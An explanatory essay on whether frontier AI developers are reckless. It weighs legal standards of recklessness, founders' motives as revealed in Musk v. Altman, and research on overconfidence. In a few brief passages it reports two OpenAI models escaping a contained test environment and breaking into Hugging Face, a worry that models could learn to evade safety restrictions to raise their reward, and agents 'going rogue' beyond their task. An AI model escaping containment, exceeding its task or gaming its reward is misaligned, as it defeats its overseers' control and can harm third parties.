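# Developers' motives and the risk of reckless AI development

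## What does it mean to build AI recklessly?

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and the AI division of SpaceX. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, have both said publicly that AI could destroy civilization, yet their companies continue to build it. Critics inside and outside the industry call this reckless.

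The word "reckless" became common in the autumn of 2026. In October, Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City lawmakers that "companies are being extremely reckless given the stakes" (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026). In November, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which condemns Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The signatories object that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors, which then do the same) while racing to achieve it first. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and put it online a day before Anthropic's shares began trading (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026).

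Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment on the statement (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Earlier, when Coxon accused the company in September of "gambling with our lives", a spokesperson told reporters that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

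Coxon applied the word "reckless" to a whole industry, and the signatories applied it to one company's pursuit of power. Charges that broad are hard to test without a stricter definition and some knowledge of what a developer does.

### How developers build a model, and where danger can enter

Work on a frontier model has four stages, which overlap in practice: training, testing, internal use and release.

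A developer can make an unsafe decision long before it has a product, by rewarding the wrong thing in training or by giving a model it only partly understands too much access to other computers. Engineers first train a model on enormous quantities of text and other data, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. They then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error and receives rewards for completing tasks. The Business Standard article *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* described a worry that a model trained this way could learn to get around a safety restriction if doing so raises its score.

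Developers next test what a new model can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology. These tests can be dangerous themselves, because nobody can measure a model's skill at hacking without letting it try to hack something. Safety therefore depends heavily on how well the test is contained. In July 2026 two OpenAI models got out of a contained environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Managers also decide how long testing lasts and whether a bad result can delay a launch.

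Employees then use the model inside the company, often well before its public release. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026. Business Standard relayed an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones. If that is right, some of the riskiest systems run where outsiders cannot see them. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, includes internal use in its definition of "catastrophic risk". The definition covers foreseeable risks that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars in damage. But according to a California State Assembly bill analysis, legislators dropped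 a requirement to publish risk assessments for internally used models. Developers instead send confidential summaries to a state office, so the public learns little about these risks.

Releasing a model adds the risk that strangers will misuse it. Release can also be irreversible, because a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download cannot take them back.

Developers spread their safeguards over these stages so that a failure at one doesn't have to become a disaster. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this approach "defence-in-depth". A shortcut therefore matters even when nothing visibly goes wrong, because the remaining safeguards have to prevent more failures.

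An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software to carry out a task over many steps. An agent that makes a mistake may delete files or enter somebody's network, whereas a chatbot would only produce a bad sentence. When journalists write that an agent has "gone rogue", they mean that it acted beyond the task it was asked to perform (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*).

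A safety framework is a policy in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. City AM describes Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as setting out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires large developers to publish such a framework every year and to cover the risks of internal use in it, though developers still write the frameworks themselves.

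### The legal meaning of recklessness

The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four kinds of blame: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Under the Code, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" that a harm will result from his conduct. The disregard must also be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation, given what he was trying to do and what he knew.

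A person can be reckless without expecting harm. Someone who is practically certain that harm will follow acts *knowingly*, which is worse. So a developer who thinks a catastrophe unlikely may still be reckless. The Code gives no figure for how probable the harm must be. It refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk, which on a natural reading includes severity as well as probability. A one per cent chance of ten thousand deaths is a much graver risk than a one per cent chance of a sprained ankle.

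A criminal law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong divides the test for recklessness into a subjective part, whether the person knew of the risk, and an objective part, whether a reasonable person would have taken it. The distinction matters for AI because many developers sincerely believe that their work is worth the danger. Their sincerity is relevant, but it cannot settle whether the risk is justified.

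Negligence differs from recklessness only in the first part. The negligent person should have seen the risk but did not. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, describes negligence as the least blameworthy of the four states of mind because the person created the danger inadvertently. An honest error is less blameworthy still. Under the Code, a mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so a careful person who was wrong is neither reckless nor negligent. A careless mistake may rule out recklessness but not negligence.

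Someone who knowingly takes a large risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. The Hawaii commentary quotes a 1955 drafting note to the Code about a surgeon who performs an operation that he knows will very likely kill the patient. The surgeon is not reckless, because he reasonably thinks that the patient has "no other, safer chance".

Recklessness, negligence, honest error and a justified gamble can all cause the same damage, so the damage alone cannot show which of them occurred. In a hypothetical case, a company tests an AI agent behind a network barrier, the barrier leaks, and the agent damages a stranger's computers. If an engineer had reported the leak and a manager ran the test anyway to keep a launch date, the manager was reckless. If nobody had checked the barrier, although any competent team would have, the company was negligent. If the team had checked it thoroughly and the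 flaw was one that no expert had yet heard of, it was an honest error. The manager may have made a justified gamble if she knew of the leak, but the test was the only quick way to find out whether a model already in public use was dangerous, and she limited the exposure as far as she could.

The Code fits companies imperfectly. Its definition of "person" can include a corporation, but knowledge in a corporation is spread across many people, and an engineer may know something the chief executive has never heard. Legal scholars have also argued over whether someone is reckless if he knows in a general way that his work is dangerous but never thinks through what harm it could do. Much of the discussion of "AI risk" in company documents is similarly general. A decision can meet the Code's definition of recklessness without being a crime, because a conviction needs a specific offence and a court.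 The definition serves here only as a standard for judging decisions.

### Four questions for anyone who makes the charge

Applied to a developer, the legal test breaks down into four questions about a particular decision:

1. Was there a serious risk of harm?
2. Did the developer know of it?
3. Were precautions available?
4. Did the expected benefit justify the risk?

The first comes from the word "substantial" and the second from "consciously disregards". The last two each cover part of "unjustifiable". Both are necessary, as the surgeon example shows, because he would have been reckless if a safer operation had been available, even if the riskier one offered some benefit.

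The first question is hard to answer for a new technology, because there is no long record of accidents from which to calculate a rate. There is more evidence on the second. When Anthropic applied to sell shares in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also acknowledged that new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In November, a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to halt the development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits relied partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The lawsuit's claims are allegations. Meta declined to comment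 on them, and the other companies did not immediately respond.

Risk warnings to investors prove less than critics sometimes suppose. Companies selling shares routinely list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News. Anthropic's warning, as reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, was also conditional, since it concerned systems developed and operated without enough safeguards and oversight. Still, a company that has published such a warning can hardly claim later that the danger never occurred to it. It may remain unclear whether the people who made a given decision knew that the decision carried that risk. A safety framework can help settle this, because it records in advance a danger that the developer recognised and a precaution that it thought feasible.

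On the third question, Coxon told the council that developers do not know how to stop models from forming goals of their own and lack the safeguards to stop them acting on those goals. If he is right, the main precaution left is to slow down, which he recommended. Whether a delay by one company makes anyone safer depends on what its rivals do in the meantime.

Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely "to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". The company mentioned leaps in curing diseases and higher productivity across the economy. These benefits would be very large, and the fourth question can't be answered without counting them. But there is no formula for weighing them. The Code's drafters conceded that there is no way to state the final value judgment "that does not beg the question in the last analysis", and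 they left that judgment to the jury.

### Gains kept and losses shared

The surgeon's patient bears the risk of the operation and also stands to gain from it. But when an AI developer takes a risk, many of the people in danger have no part in the decision. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it.

Suppose a developer can earn an extra $10 million by cutting a month of testing, but the cut adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. The added expected damage is $50 million, so society as a whole has an expected net loss of $40 million. But if the developer can pay at most $500 million before going bankrupt, its own expected loss is only $5 million, and it expects to come out $5 million ahead. People at the company could choose the shortcut without being ignorant or malicious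 if they correctly calculated the company's own gains and losses and considered nothing else.

The figures are invented, but the gap between damage and ability to pay is a real concern. Anthropic told investors that after a catastrophic AI incident, "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might lack the capacity to cover the harm, as quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Competitors would also bear some of the loss. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, even if its own models played no part. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. That is a fair description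 of such filings, whose purpose is to protect buyers of shares.

Benefits can spill over too. A company that helped to cure a disease would collect only a fraction of what the cure was worth, so a developer's private accounts may understate both the good and the harm it does. An externality therefore doesn't prove recklessness, but it is a reason to distrust a developer's own answer to the fourth question.

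### From motive to accident

The four questions apply to one decision at a time and don't explain why people make such decisions. One possible explanation has five links: motive, judgement of risk, decision, organisational habit, accident. For example, a research team might want so badly to be first with a new capability that its members put the chance of trouble lower than a disinterested engineer would. They skip a safety check. Nothing goes wrong, so the next team skips it too, and within a year hardly anyone remembers that the check was compulsory. Eventually, a model that the check would have caught causes an accident.

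The first team knew which check it was skipping, so it may have been reckless. The last team has never thought about the check, which looks more like negligence, even though that team runs the greater risk.

Any of the links may fail. Ambitious people can judge danger soundly, and a firm rule can stop a bad judgement from becoming a bad decision. Careful organisations also have accidents when they work with machinery they do not fully understand, as every AI developer does. The evidence is uneven too, because accidents and some decisions leave documents, while the public learns about motives and private estimates mostly from what people choose to say about themselves.

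*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an early systematic account of the wider problem, sorts the dangers by cause into malicious use (intentional), an "AI race" (structural), "organizational risks" (accidental) and "rogue AIs" (internal to the system). Reckless development belongs mainly to the race and organisational categories. In the race category, competition pushes companies to deploy unsafe systems although this is "in no one's best interest". The organisational category includes companies that neglect safety research, suppress internal concerns or lack a strong safety culture. Safety culture is a term from the nuclear industry for the shared priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed, cost or prestige. Dan Hendrycks, the first author, directs the Center for AI Safety and signed the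 2026 statement against Anthropic, so the paper and the statement are not independent opinions.

The categories are not sharply separated. Knowingly taking a risk is not quite an accident, and the passage on recklessness comes under malicious use. It describes a hypothetical case in which several research groups could each publish an AI system with biological skills, useful for medicine and perhaps for weapons. Only one group has to publish, so the least cautious may decide for all of them. If ten groups each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is only about 35 per cent.

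## What do the builders of advanced AI want?

Most of the direct evidence about what AI's builders want comes from a lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, Greg Brockman, now its president, the scientist Ilya Sutskever and others. Musk left in 2018, started a rival company in 2023 and sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, which they deny. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. By then the two sides had made public years of the founders' emails and parts of a journal that Brockman had kept since 2010. Mint's *The secret diary that Has spilled into the Musk vs. OpenAI feud* reports that when OpenAI's lawyer asked Brockman what audience he had written the journal for, he answered "Myself".

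No court case has exposed the private papers of Anthropic's, Google's or Meta's leaders on this scale, so the evidence about their motives is mostly what they chose to publish. If their motives look purer than those of OpenAI's founders, this difference in evidence may be the only reason.

### Scientific curiosity

In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two years later physicists found a much better design, which made the bomb more feasible and more interesting but no less destructive. In 1954, at a US Atomic Energy Commission hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that his committee's report would have had a different tone if its members had known of this design. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you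 go ahead and do it," he explained, and you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, expected governments to use AI to terrorise people, Raffi Khatchadourian reported in *The New Yorker* in 2015. When asked why he continued his research, Hinton said that he could give the usual arguments, but that in truth "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023, after leaving Google, he told Cade Metz of *The New York Times* that he used to answer that question by paraphrasing Oppenheimer, but no longer did.

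Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, called self-play "magical" in an email to Musk in June 2017. In self-play, AI systems improve by competing against copies of themselves. In another email a month later, he listed problems he wanted to solve, such as how to build a system that is curious or discovers the causes of things. He compared AI researchers to physicists who need a big enough particle accelerator, and asked for an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. He thought that less than $10 billion of hardware might eventually be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI (2024) published both emails in its defence against Musk.

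Curiosity about frontier AI is therefore expensive to satisfy. Unlike a mathematician working with a pencil, Sutskever needed investors to pursue his questions, and investors usually want something in return. His excitement does not show that he ignored the danger, and the same email described OpenAI's business as building *safe* AGI.

### Recognition and a place in history

Few people write down that they want to be famous, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. On 6 November 2017, Brockman made notes on a discussion with Musk about raising money. Musk had doubted that anyone would give a nonprofit the billions it needed. Brockman wrote that if the team raised the money, they would have proved to Musk that they could "outperform him even at something he's great at". OpenAI published extracts from the notes, including this line, in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Brockman needed the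 money, but he plainly also wanted to outdo a famous man at something that man did well.

In a July 2017 email, Sutskever wrote that with enough funding, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". This may reflect a wish to matter in history, a wish for AGI's arrival to go well, or both.

Reputation was also useful to the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 email in which Musk told his colleagues that OpenAI needed a significant result within six to nine months "to show that we are for real", because that would attract talented researchers. Companies that hurry to announce a breakthrough may be doing so to recruit.

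In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic criticised some AI company leaders for talking as if it were their mission to bring about the future single-handedly, like prophets. He thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world alone. His critics would reply that Anthropic's founders also think a great deal depends on their company.

### Money

In its first months, OpenAI asked people to take less money than they could earn elsewhere. According to Brockman's emails in the archive, the initial offer to the founding team was $175,000 a year. One researcher he hoped to hire was earning $800,000 at Facebook, mostly in shares, and worried about the pay cut. Another was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock at Google. People who accepted such offers can't have been trying to maximise their immediate income, although some may have expected their shares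 or reputations to become valuable later. OpenAI did compete on pay when it had to. When Altman heard that the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, adding that he thought they were "all motivated by the mission".

Altman had foreseen that money might distort people's judgement. In June 2015 he suggested giving researchers shares in start-ups backed by Y Combinator, the investment firm he then ran, so that their financial gain would be "uncorrelated to what they build". He thought this would reduce the conflict of interest. OpenAI abandoned this approach in 2019, when it created a for-profit subsidiary and began giving employees a financial interest in the company itself.

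The best-known evidence about money is a line in Brockman's journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", from an entry that Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017. Musk's lawyers questioned him about it in a pretrial deposition. *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), a summary on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that Brockman conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered" to him. At trial he testified that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two answers are compatible, since a secondary motive can still decide a close question.

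By then Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman also admitted that he had never made a $100,000 donation he had promised in 2015 when asking others for money. He defended the conversion by telling the court that the nonprofit held more than $150 billion of equity and was therefore the best-resourced nonprofit in history (TechCentral.ie reported both remarks).

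Anthropic's founders also became very rich on paper. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of them had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it will be good evidence that spending on themselves was not their main aim. They would still have some incentive to raise the company's value, because that would give them more to donate.

The size of these stakes matters more than who was greedy in 2017. A researcher may join a small laboratory out of curiosity and, ten years later, own shares that would lose much of their value if the company stopped for a year. She may still be just as curious, but she would now lose far more money by being cautious.

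### Personal control

In April 2016 Musk wrote that he helped create OpenAI so that AI's "power is widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". Eighteen months later he and his co-founders quarrelled over how much control he would have over a proposed for-profit version of OpenAI.

OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his go-between, wrote at the time that he "sounded fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI also says that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, that he insisted on control because not having it had hurt him before, and that he talked about his children controlling AGI. Those last details come from one party to a lawsuit, writing years later.

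On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the proposed structure would let him end up with absolute control of AGI. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could use AGI to create a dictatorship, and they argued that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk do the same. They were also wary of Altman. They did not understand why the CEO title was so important to him, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" The email is unusually revealing because Sutskever and Brockman were close colleagues of Altman writing with no lawsuit in view, and after two years of working with him they still could not tell what he wanted. Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he wrote, he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create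 a startup", as reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

A person can seek control out of vanity or because he trusts nobody else with a dangerous machine. Musk seems to have been motivated at least partly by the second reason. He wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". But anyone who believes himself uniquely trustworthy will want power for the good of the world, so his sincerity does little to reassure people who disagree with him. Altman's first plan for OpenAI was less personal but still gave control to a small group. A foundation would use the technology for the good of the world, and five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious.

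The 2026 statement against Anthropic accuses the company of trying to amass power. Its signatories infer this from Anthropic's conduct and public arguments. No private records like those OpenAI's founders left have come out to confirm or refute the accusation.

### Public benefit

Developers expressed a hope of doing good in their earliest private messages as well as in press releases. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a laboratory that would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. He later planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman had little reason to invent such concerns in a private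 note, except that Musk was a prospective backer and Altman knew he shared them.

The founders may have believed in their cause, but they also understood that it would attract staff. A draft of OpenAI's launch announcement included a promise to benefit humanity "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Musk told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract the best people. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", but that it would be acceptable not to share the science as AI came closer.

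Other developers began in much the same way. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book on DeepMind, told Persuasion that two of its founders, Hassabis and Shane Legg, met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then conceived of OpenAI as safer than DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't think it was safe enough. Hassabis has long described his aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 letter that he wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Hassabis and Zuckerberg made these statements in public and gave up nothing by making them.

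Some employees believe that the danger is large and continue to work on AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Fortune (2026). The journalist Andrew Marantz has reported on an employee who expected a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and stayed, though an anecdote is weaker evidence than a signed statement from a senior researcher. Both cases show awareness of the risk, but neither shows a motive. Somebody in Hubinger's position might stay because he hopes to reduce the risk from inside, because he thinks that a careful developer should be the first to build advanced AI, or because the work is absorbing and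 well paid.

### What surveys of researchers asked

Surveys could in principle show what motivates thousands of researchers on average, rather than just a few famous people. The available ones cover what researchers expect and approve of, but not why they do the work.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received 2,778 responses, a rate of about 15 per cent. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent to future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 70 per cent of respondents thought that society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did.

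*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, addressed responsibility more directly. The team surveyed researchers who had published at two large machine learning conferences, and 524 responded, about 17 per cent of those contacted. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. A majority also agreed that research institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. These answers are evidence that many researchers feel some responsibility for how others use their work, though some who support review in principle might object if it held back their own papers.

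With response rates this low, people who care about safety may have been more likely to respond, and most respondents did not work for frontier developers. A survey that asked about motives directly would also be hard to trust, because hardly anyone admits to being motivated by fame.

### Why motives are hard to establish

The documents rarely show one motive in isolation. When Brockman considered Musk's terms in September 2017, he wrote that accepting them would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He was considering control and money together, at a time when he was also weighing money against a mission to benefit humanity. Asking which of these motives was the real one would be a mistake, because most people take a job for several reasons and could not say how much each one counted.

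Statements about one's own motives are also self-serving, especially in court. Brockman had good reason to say that money came second, just as Musk's lawyers had good reason to present him as greedy. Molo began his cross-examination of Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI questioned Musk's motives in turn, arguing that he had sued mainly to damage a competitor.

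Litigation is a valuable source because it reveals documents that nobody wrote for the public, but the parties choose which lines the public sees. In one filing, Musk's lawyers quoted him as having insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a "philanthropic endeavor". In the longer call notes that OpenAI published, he was asking how to "transition from non-profit" to something philanthropic that was also a corporation, so the words the filing left out change the meaning considerably.

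Brockman's most damaging sentence is harder to interpret. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they formed a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". In September, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman would like to continue with the nonprofit structure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as saying the record contained "substantial evidence" that OpenAI's leaders knowingly gave false assurances to enrich themselves. OpenAI says that Musk was demanding a commitment and that Brockman refused to give one precisely because it might turn out to be false. In the same notes, Brockman wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without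 him, which could be read either as admitting to a planned wrong or as a sign of conscience. OpenAI also selected the extracts it presented, and marked an omission in the middle of them.

The trial did not settle whether OpenAI's founders were motivated by greed. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported after two weeks of testimony that no smoking-gun document had emerged, and quoted the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as saying that the case came down to whom the jurors believed. They did not have to decide that, because on 18 May 2026 the advisory jury found unanimously, in under two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims. In CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI's lawyer called the suit a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk called the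 outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal.

Brockman also stopped writing about OpenAI in his journal in 2023. The frankest evidence about any frontier developer therefore concerns a company that had 55 employees in the summer of 2017 and no product resembling ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about what drives the same people now.

### What each motive would lead one to expect

Recklessness means consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, whatever the motive. Even a person who wants to cure cancer can be reckless, while greed can lead a developer to be careful, if only because accidents are expensive. Motives help predict which precautions a developer will be tempted to skip, but they are hard to discern, so conduct is usually a better guide.

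| Motive | Conduct to expect | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific curiosity | Researchers press on with risky experiments even when no product depends on them | They drop a promising line of work as too dangerous before trying it |
| Recognition | The company announces firsts before outsiders can check them, and is slow to admit errors | It withholds an impressive result without seeking credit for doing so |
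| Money | Launches follow rivals' releases and funding rounds, and testing shrinks when revenue is at stake | It gives up large revenue for a safety reason that customers would never notice |
| Personal control | Leaders resist boards, auditors and laws that could overrule them | They give outsiders the power to stop a project, and respect its use |
| Public benefit | The company accepts costly delays, publishes bad test results and supports rules that bind itself | It weakens a safeguard once the safeguard becomes expensive, with no evidence that the danger has fallen |

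Much conduct fits more than one row. A fast launch might come from greed, or from a sincere belief that the world will be safer if this company leads. A delay might reflect conscience, fear of lawsuits or a model that doesn't work yet. Decisions are most informative when different motives would lead to different choices. For example, OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Someone who cared only about the result for humanity could keep that promise without much regret, but it would be very hard to keep for someone who wanted the money, the credit or the control.

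## How can pride and ambition distort judgements of risk?

Wanting to be first can make a project look safer to its developer than it is. Ambitious people may overrate their own skill, or find reasons to think a danger is small or somebody else's responsibility. Even if every developer judged the danger without bias, the one with the most optimistic estimate could end up deciding for all the others.

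### Overconfidence

Overconfident people may expect to do better than they will, overrate themselves compared with others, or be too sure that their estimates are accurate. Professionals make this last mistake too. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites a study in which Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues asked senior finance executives at US companies for a range that they were 80 per cent sure would contain the stock market's annual return. The actual return fell inside the range only 33 per cent of the time.

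People who start businesses tend to overrate themselves compared with others. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Arnold Cooper and two colleagues, 81 per cent gave their own business at least a 70 per cent chance of success, but only 39 per cent rated the chances of a business like theirs that highly.

The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied this problem with a laboratory game in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). In each round, a dozen or more participants decided separately whether to enter a market, knowing its capacity, which was the number of entrants it could support. The experimenters ranked the entrants. The top entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. So if the capacity was four and nine people entered, five of them lost $10 each and the entrants as a group broke even. If a tenth person entered, the group lost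 $10 overall.

In some rounds the experimenters ranked people at random, and in others by their score on puzzles or trivia questions. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill. The difference was greatest in sessions where people had volunteered after being told that skill would matter. In the skill rounds of those sessions, the entrants as a group tended to lose money. Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake "reference group neglect". As Collins explains in *Overconfidence*, the volunteers seem to have forgotten that their opponents had also signed up because they thought they were good.

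AI founders could easily make the same mistake. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic each set out to be safer than an existing developer. They may have been right, but they were comparing themselves with rivals who had also chosen this work because they thought they would do it well.

Other researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Don Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered an industry when it looked easy to compete in, and too few when it looked difficult. Hardly anyone thinks that building safe AI is easy, so this result suggests that developers might underrate themselves, unless they have come to see the problem as easier than it is. Grieco and Hogarth dispute the explanation itself. They found in an experiment that people like to bet on uncertain outcomes in areas where they feel competent, and concluded that overconfidence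 as such "plays no role". If they are right, correcting people's opinions of themselves would not stop them from entering.

The best-known evidence from real companies concerns acquisitions. Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, studied 394 large US companies between 1980 and 1994. They measured chief executives' overconfidence by what they did with their share options, rather than relying on what they said about themselves. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the price on the day the company granted it. A chief executive's pay and career already depend heavily on one company, so once the share price has risen far enough, a cautious executive will use the option and sell the shares. Malmendier and Tate classified executives as overconfident if they instead held options into the options' final year even though the shares were worth at least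 40 per cent more than the fixed price.

The overconfident group made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years (16 per cent), compared with 343 of 3,249 (11 per cent) for the other executives. The overconfident group's odds of making an acquisition (years with one divided by years without) were 65 per cent higher, a figure that also appears in the published version (2008). Investors also responded less favourably to this group's deals, with shareholders losing an average of 0.90 per cent over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12 per cent for the other executives' companies.

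Malmendier and Tate settled on overconfidence as the explanation for why some executives held on to their options. Executives might also wait because they have good news that outsiders lack, but those who waited typically made less than they would have by selling and diversifying, and the market reacted worse to their deals. They also preferred to pay for deals in cash, which would be less likely if they simply enjoyed risk. Executives who knowingly built empires at their shareholders' expense would have sold their own shares early. Malmendier and Tate found similar results when they classified executives by whether the business press called them "confident" and "optimistic" or "cautious" and "steady".

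These executives apparently believed in their deals and had a lot of their own money at stake, but neither fact made their judgement sound. Stockton Rush, whose company built the Titan submersible, died aboard it when it imploded in 2023. An AI executive's remark that he would die in an AI catastrophe like everyone else is evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is competent.

Malmendier and Tate cite earlier psychological research in which people were especially overconfident about outcomes they thought they controlled and were highly committed to. Both conditions fit the founder of an AI company at least as well as an executive buying a competitor. But the stock market reacts to an acquisition within days, whereas a developer who misjudges the risk of a rare disaster may see only good results for years.

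### Motivated reasoning and moral disengagement

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. In one of her earlier experiments, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the claim, heavy and light drinkers did not differ in this way.

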